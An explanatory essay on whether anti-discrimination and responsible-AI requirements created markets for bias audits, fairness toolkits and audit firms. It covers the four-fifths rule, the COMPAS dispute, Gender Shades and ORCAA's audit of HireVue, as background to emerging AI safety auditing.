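# Did fairness and responsible-AI requirements create markets that later shaped AI safety practice?

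## Anti-discrimination law and the trades that grow around it

Fairness requirements for artificial intelligence are laws, agency rules and company policies meant to stop algorithms from disadvantaging people by race, sex or another protected trait. From about 2016, pressure of this kind led to free software for measuring bias, firms that sell audits of algorithms, and responsible-AI teams, which technology companies assign to find and reduce the social harms of their AI products. Companies later cut many of those teams, lawmakers narrowed or repealed some of the laws, and several of the sellers changed owners or products. A similar trade is now forming around AI safety, the effort to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have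 agreed under a White House accord to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Two open questions are how much of today's safety practice came from the fairness market, and whether that market's course predicts how an industry that checks AI safety will form, consolidate or shrink.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

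The fairness market grew out of the legal doctrine of disparate impact. A rule or tool that looks neutral has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In the United States, the doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had previously given only to white employees. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants. The state had long sent Black students to inferior segregated schools. The lower court had found no intent to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

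The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against the company. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity by showing that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the diploma and test requirements without studying whether either predicted good work, and employees who met neither continued to do well in the departments concerned.

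In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies turned the doctrine into a procedure by issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines, which the EEOC (2024) still had on its books, require employers to keep records of whom they select by sex, race and ethnic group. If a test has an adverse impact (the Guidelines' term for disparate impact) on a group, the agencies regard it as discriminatory unless the employer validates it with a study showing, for instance, that scores predict important elements of job performance. The study must also look for alternatives that would disadvantage the group less. If an employer keeps no such records and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact. Employers can pay others to do this skilled work.

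The Guidelines also include a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, the impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70, and the rule flags the result. A two-proportion test, which measures how easily chance alone could explain a gap between two rates, gives a less definite answer. It divides the gap by the spread that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

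z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the overall selection rate, 81 of 300, or 27%. The gap is 0.09 and the spread is about 0.054, so z is about 1.65, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a test for a gap in either direction. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. With ten times as many people, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but z rises to about 5.2 and chance becomes a very poor explanation. The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, as the last row of the table shows.

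| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 21 of 100 | 0.70 | flagged | 1.65 |
| 600 of 2,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | flagged | 5.2 |
| 6,000 of 20,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | not flagged | 5.4 |

The EEOC text of the Guidelines treats the rule as a prompt to look further and allows for both kinds of disagreement. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not be if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant.

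Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, note that courts apply such measures in retrospect, to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny, while developers who adopt them as fairness metrics apply them in advance, as a target for the model to hit. They argue that more robust statistical tests fix some of the rule's faults but share its critical limits. A four-fifths target can be easy to meet. In the example above, selecting three more women would raise the women's rate to 24% and the ratio to 0.80. The flag would disappear, but nobody would have learned whether the tool measures ability to do the job, which is what decided *Griggs*.

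### Audits and assurance

An audit examines a system or an organisation against a stated standard and reports a finding. A bias audit tests whether a system's results differ between protected groups. Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, this mainly means calculating impact ratios. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself, as when a bank's own data scientists test its credit model. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor to do the work. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company. For example, researchers might send an employer matched fictitious résumés under different names and compare the replies. By these definitions, the outside auditors whom the six AI companies have promised to hire will be second-party auditors, even if their judgement is independent, because the company chooses them, pays them and can usually limit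 what they see. Third-party auditors are free of that pressure but often have to work without access to internal records.

AI assurance is a wider term than audit. It means testing, auditing or certifying AI systems so that others, such as customers, investors, regulators or the public, can rely on claims made about them. An audit may be useful to the company that commissions it, but it gives nobody else any assurance if the company doesn't share the results.

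Financial auditing is the usual model for this. Early in its modern history, in 1844, the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and the first bodies of public accountants formed soon afterwards. Auditors do examine possible fraud, but the accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that their main product is comfort, and he described auditing as a ritual of verification. Audits can still be useful, since people with competing interests may need some regular procedure before they will deal with one another. But Power's argument means that demand for audits can grow without a matching increase in what auditors detect.

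### How a vague law finds its sellers

Parliament in 1844 named what companies had to obtain, but the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in general terms and left employers to work out how to comply. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, developed a theory of what happened next, set out in full in *Working Law* (2016). Employers created visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal performance reviews. These spread from firm to firm until managers thought the law required them. Employers' lawyers then offered them in court as evidence of good faith. According to Hetzler's review of *Working Law*, judges first mentioned the structures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant to whether an employer had broken the law, and finally deferred to their mere presence. Edelman called this process legal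 endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes to be made inside the organisations it regulates. The process produces symbolic compliance, meaning offices, policies or audits that signal obedience to a law whether or not they change outcomes.

*Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), by the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin, is a history of the people who designed and sold these measures. It credits corporate personnel managers, more than legislators or judges, with working out what equal opportunity meant in practice. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a 2018 review of Edelman's book, Dobbin writes that executives understood little of the legal detail, and that human-resources managers and diversity experts could exaggerate the risk of a lawsuit to get compliance measures adopted. He sees the same pattern outside civil rights. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress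 passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to hold executives to account. Corporations proposed ethics codes, regulators endorsed them, and consultants drafted one-size-fits-all texts that had no force.

The evidence for the judicial half of the theory is unusually systematic. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. They deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory depended on something not directly observable, such as an employer's motive. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data to study who won. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fairness from a structure without examining whether it worked. The effect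 was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour plaintiffs, so judges' conservatism cannot fully explain it.

An employer with a good grievance procedure may also have the better case, and a statistical analysis of written opinions can only partly separate the judge's deference to the procedure from the merits. Written opinions also leave out disputes that end before a ruling. This may hide some of the effect, because Dobbin reports that in Edelman's other data, plaintiffs' lawyers advise clients to drop suits once the employer produces a diversity programme. Dobbin calls the evidence overwhelming, but he contributes to the same line of research and is sympathetic to it. His review describes companies that promote men at twice the rate of women, an impact ratio of 0.50, and still satisfy judges with mandatory diversity training and annual performance ratings.

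Critics mostly accept that managers reshape the law, but they dispute that the managerial version of a legal duty always works against equality, an objection made in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019). Findings that Edelman's own group cites support this objection. Krieger and colleagues note that structures with tangible goals and accountability for meeting them raise the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes do little. The difference seems to be whether anyone checks results. This fits Edelman's account, as described in *Let's Talk* (2019), which expects symbolic compliance to flourish where the law is ambiguous, clear outcome measures are lacking, and legal intermediaries such as consultants and lawyers are present.

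An impact ratio is a sort of outcome measure, and anyone with the data can recompute it. This gives a bias audit an advantage over a mission statement or a training course. The advantage is smaller if the law only requires the employer to calculate the ratio and attaches no consequence to the result.

### When a requirement has created a market

A trade that surrounds a law may exist because of that law, or it may have grown for other reasons, with the law serving as a selling point. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish the two cases.

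Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If a requirement created a market, most sales should come after the requirement, or at least after lawmakers had made it likely. If firms were already earning money from the same service years earlier, that counts against the claim. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a scandal can prompt both the law and the purchases. A comparison with similar companies in places that passed no such law would be much stronger.

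Buyers' stated reasons are better evidence of why they bought. A contract, tender or interview in which the customer cites the law is good evidence, but a seller's brochure that cites it is much weaker, because the personnel trade gained so much by exaggerating legal risk. Customers may also buy an audit because a client insists on one or because a newspaper has embarrassed them, and such motives can sustain a market without a statute.

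Evidence that demand falls when the law is withdrawn is the hardest to find. The United States is now running a rough test of this with disparate impact. A 2025 executive order led federal agencies to drop the doctrine from their enforcement. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers into racial discrimination. The EEOC has since sent a proposed withdrawal of its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The withdrawal is only partial, because the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes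 EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

It is unclear how demand has changed. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists report fewer new clients in recent years for broad audits of pay, promotion and screening. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer at the personnel-services firm Engage PEO, has seen no major shift. An economist at another firm says employers are more interested than before in analyses that combine race, gender and age, including how workplace practices affect white men. These are the impressions of a few advisers, unsupported by counts, and the decline the labour economists describe cannot be attributed to any single change in the law.

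Demand that survives a repeal is even harder to interpret. Employers may have found the audits useful, or they may expect the law to return. Bloomberg Government quotes Camfield warning clients that the next administration could revert to the old enforcement priorities. Sellers can also find a new reason for customers to buy the same product. Anti-discrimination law had created a market for equal-opportunity programmes, and that market survived when the Reagan administration weakened enforcement in the 1980s. According to Dobbin's history, personnel managers recast the programmes as diversity management and defended them as good for business.

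## 2016 to 2020: Published bias findings and free fairness toolkits

The first strong pressure to test algorithms for bias came from journalists and academics. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the methods of a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A private company, Northpointe, sold the tool. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public-records request, then kept those scored before trial and looked up their later arrests. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as higher risk.

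ProPublica had two years of follow-up data for 7,214 defendants scored by COMPAS. Of the defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest within that time, so the score predicted new arrests about equally well for both groups. The error rates differed much more. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the right comparison was the new-arrest rate among defendants with higher-risk scores, which was similar for both groups.

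### How a score can pass one fairness test and fail another

Northpointe and ProPublica both had their arithmetic right, but they measured different things. Northpointe used predictive parity, which compares the share of people above the high-risk cutoff who reoffend in each group. It is closely related to calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. ProPublica compared error rates. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low-risk. A tool has equal error rates if both shares are the same in every group.

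Suppose a tool rates people in groups A and B as high-risk or low-risk. In both groups, 60% of those rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk reoffend, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of all members who reoffend, which is 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High risk | 750 | 500 |
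| High risk and reoffend | 450 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Low risk | 250 | 500 |
| Low risk and reoffend | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

To match group A's higher base rate, the tool has to label three-quarters of that group high-risk, including more of the people who would never have reoffended. In group B, it labels more of the people who do reoffend low-risk. The COMPAS data follow this pattern.

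Equalising the error rates breaks the calibration. If the tool wrongly flagged 40% of non-reoffenders and missed 20% of reoffenders in both groups, 67% of the people it flagged in group A would reoffend, but only 57% of those in group B. The same label would then indicate a higher risk to a judge when the defendant was from group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relationship as a formula:

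FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula follows from counting. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number of people flagged in error, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p isn't, FPR must differ between them. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, a tool with identical PPV and FNR for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

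Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score across groups for people who don't. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The theorem also applies to scores assigned by people.

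The mathematics doesn't settle which measure should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score isn't calibrated, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can harm people. If a high-risk label added ten months of detention in the example above, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve six extra months on average, compared with a little over three in group B.

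The reporters calculated the base rates from new arrests, since nobody has a record of all crimes. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates comes from policing, and a calibrated score will reproduce it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in the files built to study reoffending within two years. The base rates above are therefore best taken as approximate, though the algebra doesn't depend on their exact values.

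Because of this dispute, a vendor that failed one reputable bias test could truthfully advertise that it had passed another. The impact ratio avoids the conflict because it compares only how often each group gets the good outcome, regardless of whether the predictions were right. In the example, 25% of group A and 50% of group B get the favourable low-risk label, so the impact ratio is 0.50. The tool clearly fails the four-fifths rule even though it is perfectly calibrated.

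### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The COMPAS dispute was about definitions, but the next widely noticed finding was much harder to argue with. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. In two existing test sets they examined, 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a service could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels.

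The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. Broken down by both sex and skin type, they ranged from zero for Microsoft on lighter-skinned men to 34.7% for IBM on darker-skinned women. The African photographs were generally lower in quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South African members alone, whose photographs were more uniform and whose skin types varied widely. The services still did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 24% to 36%.

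In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini re-tested the three companies named in *Gender Shades* and also tested Amazon and Kairos, publishing the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the 2017 error rates in per cent, followed by the gap in percentage points between each company's best- and worst-served groups.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
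|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | – | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in about 190. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and also rose overall, so in this case fairness did not reduce performance. In 2018 Amazon's service made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, about the same error rate for that group as IBM and Face++ had before the publicity.

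This is good evidence that the named companies could fix the problem quickly once they wanted to, but weaker evidence that being named made them do it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and the sample is only five companies. Still, IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

The re-test also gave a reason for outside testing. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, counting only results in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Success on the test also didn't carry over to other uses. A 2019 study of 189 face-recognition algorithms by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, examined whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person. False matches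 were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020, during US protests for racial equality, IBM left the facial-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until a federal law regulated the technology.

The COMPAS analysis and *Gender Shades* were third-party audits that needed only public records or ordinary customer access. They changed products and public opinion, but no client paid for them, so they could not in themselves be a market.

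### What the toolkits measure

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of fairness measures and corrections, scattered across papers and separate pieces of code. Fairness toolkits gathered them into software that data scientists could install. The University of Chicago released one of the first, Aequitas, in May 2018 (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018). A user uploads a system's decisions, along with the true outcomes if known, and picks a reference group. Aequitas then divides each group's error rates by those of the reference group. In its developers' example setting, a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 counts as fair. The lower limit is the four-fifths rule, which the developers extended from selection rates to all types of error.

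When this method is applied to ProPublica's figures, with white defendants as the reference group, the result depends on which error rate is compared. The ratio of false positive rates is 1.91, well outside the range. The ratio of false discovery rates, the share of flagged people who don't reoffend, is 0.91, which passes.

Aequitas only measured bias, while IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) also offered ways to reduce it. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) report in *AI Fairness 360* that the first version had more than 71 measures and nine correction algorithms, taken from eight published papers. Microsoft started Fairlearn in May 2018. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairlearn* that the toolkit's central tool calculates any performance measure, such as an error rate, separately for each group and reports the differences or ratios between groups. Fairlearn can also plot several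 models by accuracy and a fairness measure on one chart, so that the user can compare how each model trades one against the other.

Google's What-If Tool is more visual. A user can change a detail in one person's record, see whether the model's prediction changes, and compare results across groups, mostly without writing code. Amazon built its fairness tool into the cloud service where customers train and run their models. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) describes a feature that looks for bias in the data before training, in the trained model, and in the model's predictions after deployment. It also helps explain individual predictions.

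### Three places to correct a model

Toolkits can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data. One pre-processing method in AIF360, reweighing, gives some past cases more weight than others. Suppose an employer hired 30 of 50 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants. The overall hiring rate is 40%, so if hiring were unrelated to sex, the employer would have hired 20 of each. Reweighing gives each hired woman a weight of 2 (20 / 10) and each hired man a weight of two-thirds (20 / 30), and adjusts the rejected applicants in the same way. Both sexes then have a 40% hiring rate in the weighted data, and an ordinary learning algorithm can train on it without modification. The method assumes that the old gap was unjustified, which can't be checked using the data alone.

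An in-training correction changes the objective a model is trained on. In adversarial debiasing, which both AIF360 and Fairlearn include, two models train together. One predicts an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The other, the adversary, uses only those predictions to infer the borrower's sex. Training adjusts the first model to make its own predictions more accurate and the adversary's less accurate, so that its predictions reveal as little as possible about sex. Fairlearn also lets the user set a limit, such as a maximum difference in false negative rates between groups, and searches for the most accurate model that stays within it.

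Post-processing changes how a model's scores become decisions without changing the model. Fairlearn's version picks a separate cutoff for each group. If a lender approves everyone who scores above 600 and wrongly turns away more good borrowers in one group, the software might lower that group's cutoff to 570 and raise the other's to 610 until the two error rates match. This works even on a model bought from someone else, since all it needs from the model is the scores. But the lender must know each applicant's group and treat applicants differently because of it. That is a serious obstacle in US hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

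Bellamy and colleagues tested the corrections on three public datasets, including the COMPAS data, and repeated each test on 25 random splits. Reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. A post-processing method that switches borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group improved fairness considerably but reduced accuracy, and two other post-processing methods changed little. On the smallest dataset, with 1,000 records, the fairness measures varied so much between splits that a single run could easily have misled a user. All of these results come from benchmark data, and the decisions were not applied to anyone.

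### What practitioners made of them

The toolkits' developers soon found that users had more trouble choosing a fairness measure than computing one. Before releasing Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues had data scientists and policymakers try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on which one suited their problem. The developers responded with a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a measure. It starts with practical matters, such as whether the decision helps people or punishes them. A city that offers housing assistance should worry most about the needy people it misses, while one that sends inspectors to issue fines should worry about the people it wrongly targets. IBM had a similar problem with its online demonstration. Early versions let users choose the dataset, the protected trait and the measure, which overwhelmed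 even people familiar with AI. The final version asked them to choose only a dataset and then showed five measures at once.

Independent studies of the intended users of such tools reached similar conclusions. For a 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 industry practitioners and surveyed 267. Many product teams thought data collection was the best place to intervene, while academic research had concentrated on correcting models. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jat Singh compared six open-source toolkits in 2021 and found several gaps between what the software could do and what practitioners needed. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) identifies ready-made measures and correction algorithms as the tools' main functions. The study, in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked, concluded that toolkits should do more to guide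 people towards using them responsibly.

Researchers have since criticized the fairness measures themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the standard practice of comparing one number with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones, as the four-fifths rule does. The problem gets worse when auditors group people by race, sex and age together, because each group is smaller. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and can show that there is too little data to tell. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to AI auditing, seven years after the first toolkits appeared.

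### Why the tools were free, and what was left to sell

IBM's stated aims were to move fairness research into industrial use and to give researchers a common framework for comparing methods. Those aims are plausible and compatible with commercial ones. AIF360's licence allows anyone to use it in a product, whereas Bellamy and colleagues note that Aequitas's licence at the time ruled out commercial use. They also remark that IBM could extend its fairness service more easily as part of "a full AI suite" with data storage and a choice of models. IBM sells such suites, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell cloud computing to companies that build models. A free tool that makes customers less nervous about deploying a model can pay for itself if they then spend more on computing. The connection is clearest for Amazon, whose product runs inside its paid service.

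Embarrassment may also have contributed. IBM and Microsoft received advance copies of *Gender Shades* in December 2017, and both had fairness toolkits under way within a year. But the first version of IBM's AIF360 wasn't a direct answer to the finding, because it was built for tables of records about people, such as loan or court data, and could not have repaired a face classifier. Legal demand is harder to see at this stage. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* lists regulation as one motive, alongside business needs and good data science, but this is a seller's account of its customers.

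Someone also had to maintain the free software. Fairlearn moved to independent governance in 2021. In 2023, Weerts and colleagues described it as under active development, with six maintainers, three of them at Microsoft.

Because the toolkits did the calculations for free, a company that wanted to charge for fairness work had to offer something else. It could offer advice, since users struggled to choose a measure, or legal interpretation. Fairlearn's documentation deliberately avoids legal terms because it treats AI fairness as related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it, and its maintainers warn that no software can fully remove bias or guarantee fairness. The most important thing the toolkits lacked was independence, because a developer who runs one on its own model is carrying out a first-party audit. The result can differ widely from an outsider's, as IBM's 3.5% did.

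An outside auditor can also examine the hiring process around a model. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the hiring service of Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on another company's platform and pass shortlists to employers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes, which is what a simple toolkit check would have reported. Among mid-salary jobs, though, women's impact ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.79, and for women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. People aged 55 and over were missing from the data, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. No measure calculated only on candidates in the system could have revealed their absence. The agency couldn't investigate the platform's part in these results because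 the supplier had not disclosed how the platform matched and ranked candidates. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a firm that carries out such audits, and has an interest in showing that a software check is not enough, but the absence of older workers is easy to verify against official labour statistics.

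## 2016 to 2022: The first algorithm audit firms

In May 2016 the Obama administration published a report on big data and civil rights. It recommended the "industry development of algorithmic auditing and external testing of big data systems". No law yet required a company to have an algorithm audited for bias. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician about to publish *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on the harms of automated scoring, quoted the recommendation on her blog and wrote that this was what she wanted to do with her life after her book tour (O'Neil 2016, *White House report on big data and civil rights*).

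Two months later, O'Neil (2016) announced O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) in *Auditing Algorithms*. The firm had a web page and a legal filing but no clients. She planned to begin as a consultant and later become a more formal auditor with open methods. The first seller therefore came before any mandate, although a government had publicly asked for such a trade.

### What the firms sold

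ORCAA grew slowly. It had six clients when MIT Technology Review's *Ethical Tech* profiled it and recommended fairness certification to businesses as good marketing. In AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said ORCAA had so far produced public documentation for only one audit, of the apartment-rating company Rentlogic. She also said the business model needed legal standards, because companies didn't believe anyone would hold them responsible. By 2020 ORCAA had worked in hiring, insurance and housing, and for public agencies. It relied on fees for income, and O'Neil had registered it as an S corporation, a US tax status that bars partnerships and other corporations from owning shares, which in practice keeps out venture capital.

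Rumman Chowdhury led responsible AI at Accenture, where she advised client companies, and left to found Parity in 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (2021). Parity sold audits and risk reviews to businesses. Chowdhury said clients usually expected her to look only at code and data, while she also wanted to examine company culture and hear from the people a system affected. Within months she had moved to Twitter to run its machine-learning ethics team, and Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, took over Parity.

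Eticas, led by Gemma Galdón-Clavell in Spain, and BABL AI, led by Shea Brown in the United States, also sell bias audits. Both founders later helped set up a professional association for algorithmic auditors, which launched in 2023. In coverage of the launch by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Galdón-Clavell complained that some clients had paid her competitors for software that was supposed to find and reduce bias, and that her firm had to tell them it did neither.

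Credo AI and Holistic AI, both founded in 2020, were among the firms selling software. Credo AI's main product is an AI governance platform where companies list their AI systems, record the risks and document compliance. Holistic AI combines a similar platform with audits. Fiddler and Arthur sold monitoring, which continues after a one-off audit would have ended. Arthur's dashboard tracks a model in use and can alert a lender, for example, that the model has begun to reject more women. O'Sullivan said banks and health-care companies were the most eager buyers.

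Venture investors backed Credo AI, Fiddler and Arthur, which could sell the same software to many clients, whereas each audit takes weeks of skilled labour. Monitoring also had uses beyond fairness, since a bank wants to know when its credit model stops working for any reason. The software companies therefore had a wider market than the auditors, and several of them later changed owners or products.

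### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

The best-known paid audit of the period was of HireVue, a Utah company whose software records job candidates answering set questions and can score the answers automatically. More than 700 employers used the software, but only about a fifth of them used the automatic scoring.

HireVue was under pressure before it hired an auditor. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. In its complaint, *In re HireVue*, EPIC accused the company of assessing applicants' appearance with a secret algorithm and of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, resigned that year over the company's reluctance to drop video analysis. In December HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing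 an independent auditor.

ORCAA audited HireVue's software in April and May 2020. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered only the ready-made tests for hiring recent graduates and other early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and psychometric games for eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The employer then interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked, and passed the rest to a human reviewer. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results such as sales or performance reviews for one employer.

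The auditors read HireVue's documents, then asked people with a stake in the system how it could fail them. They spoke to HireVue's own data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They put the answers into a grid of stakeholders and concerns, which ORCAA calls an ethical matrix, and discussed with HireVue which concerns would be fatal if they came true. The two companies then agreed a list of tasks for each serious concern.

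The auditors relied on HireVue's existing tests for score gaps between groups. HireVue would not release an assessment if the impact ratio and a significance test both showed a problem. If the evidence was mixed or the sample was small, HireVue would advise clients not to reject anyone based on the score. The earlier example of 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women would fall into this second category, because the gap is not statistically significant and HireVue wanted at least 400 people before treating a ratio as firm evidence.

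The interviews led to the finding that HireVue's software referred about 5% of videos for human scoring, at rates that differed between ethnic groups. It referred these videos because they seemed to contain too little to score. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, began scoring them automatically, and reported that the gap in referral rates had closed. The report gives no figures on whether those candidates did better under the algorithm than under a human reviewer.

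The report lists 20 steps. HireVue had taken or begun six of them before the audit and completed four since. The other ten, including studies of how accents affect scores and of who drops out midway, were in progress or planned. HireVue reported the status of each step, and ORCAA did not check it. Overall, ORCAA found that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also concluded that the scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, though this does not show that high scorers do the job well.

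### What HireVue announced

On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) published a press release that quoted the overall finding and called the audited product "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The auditors had encouraged the company to pick a difficult case because hard examples are more instructive.

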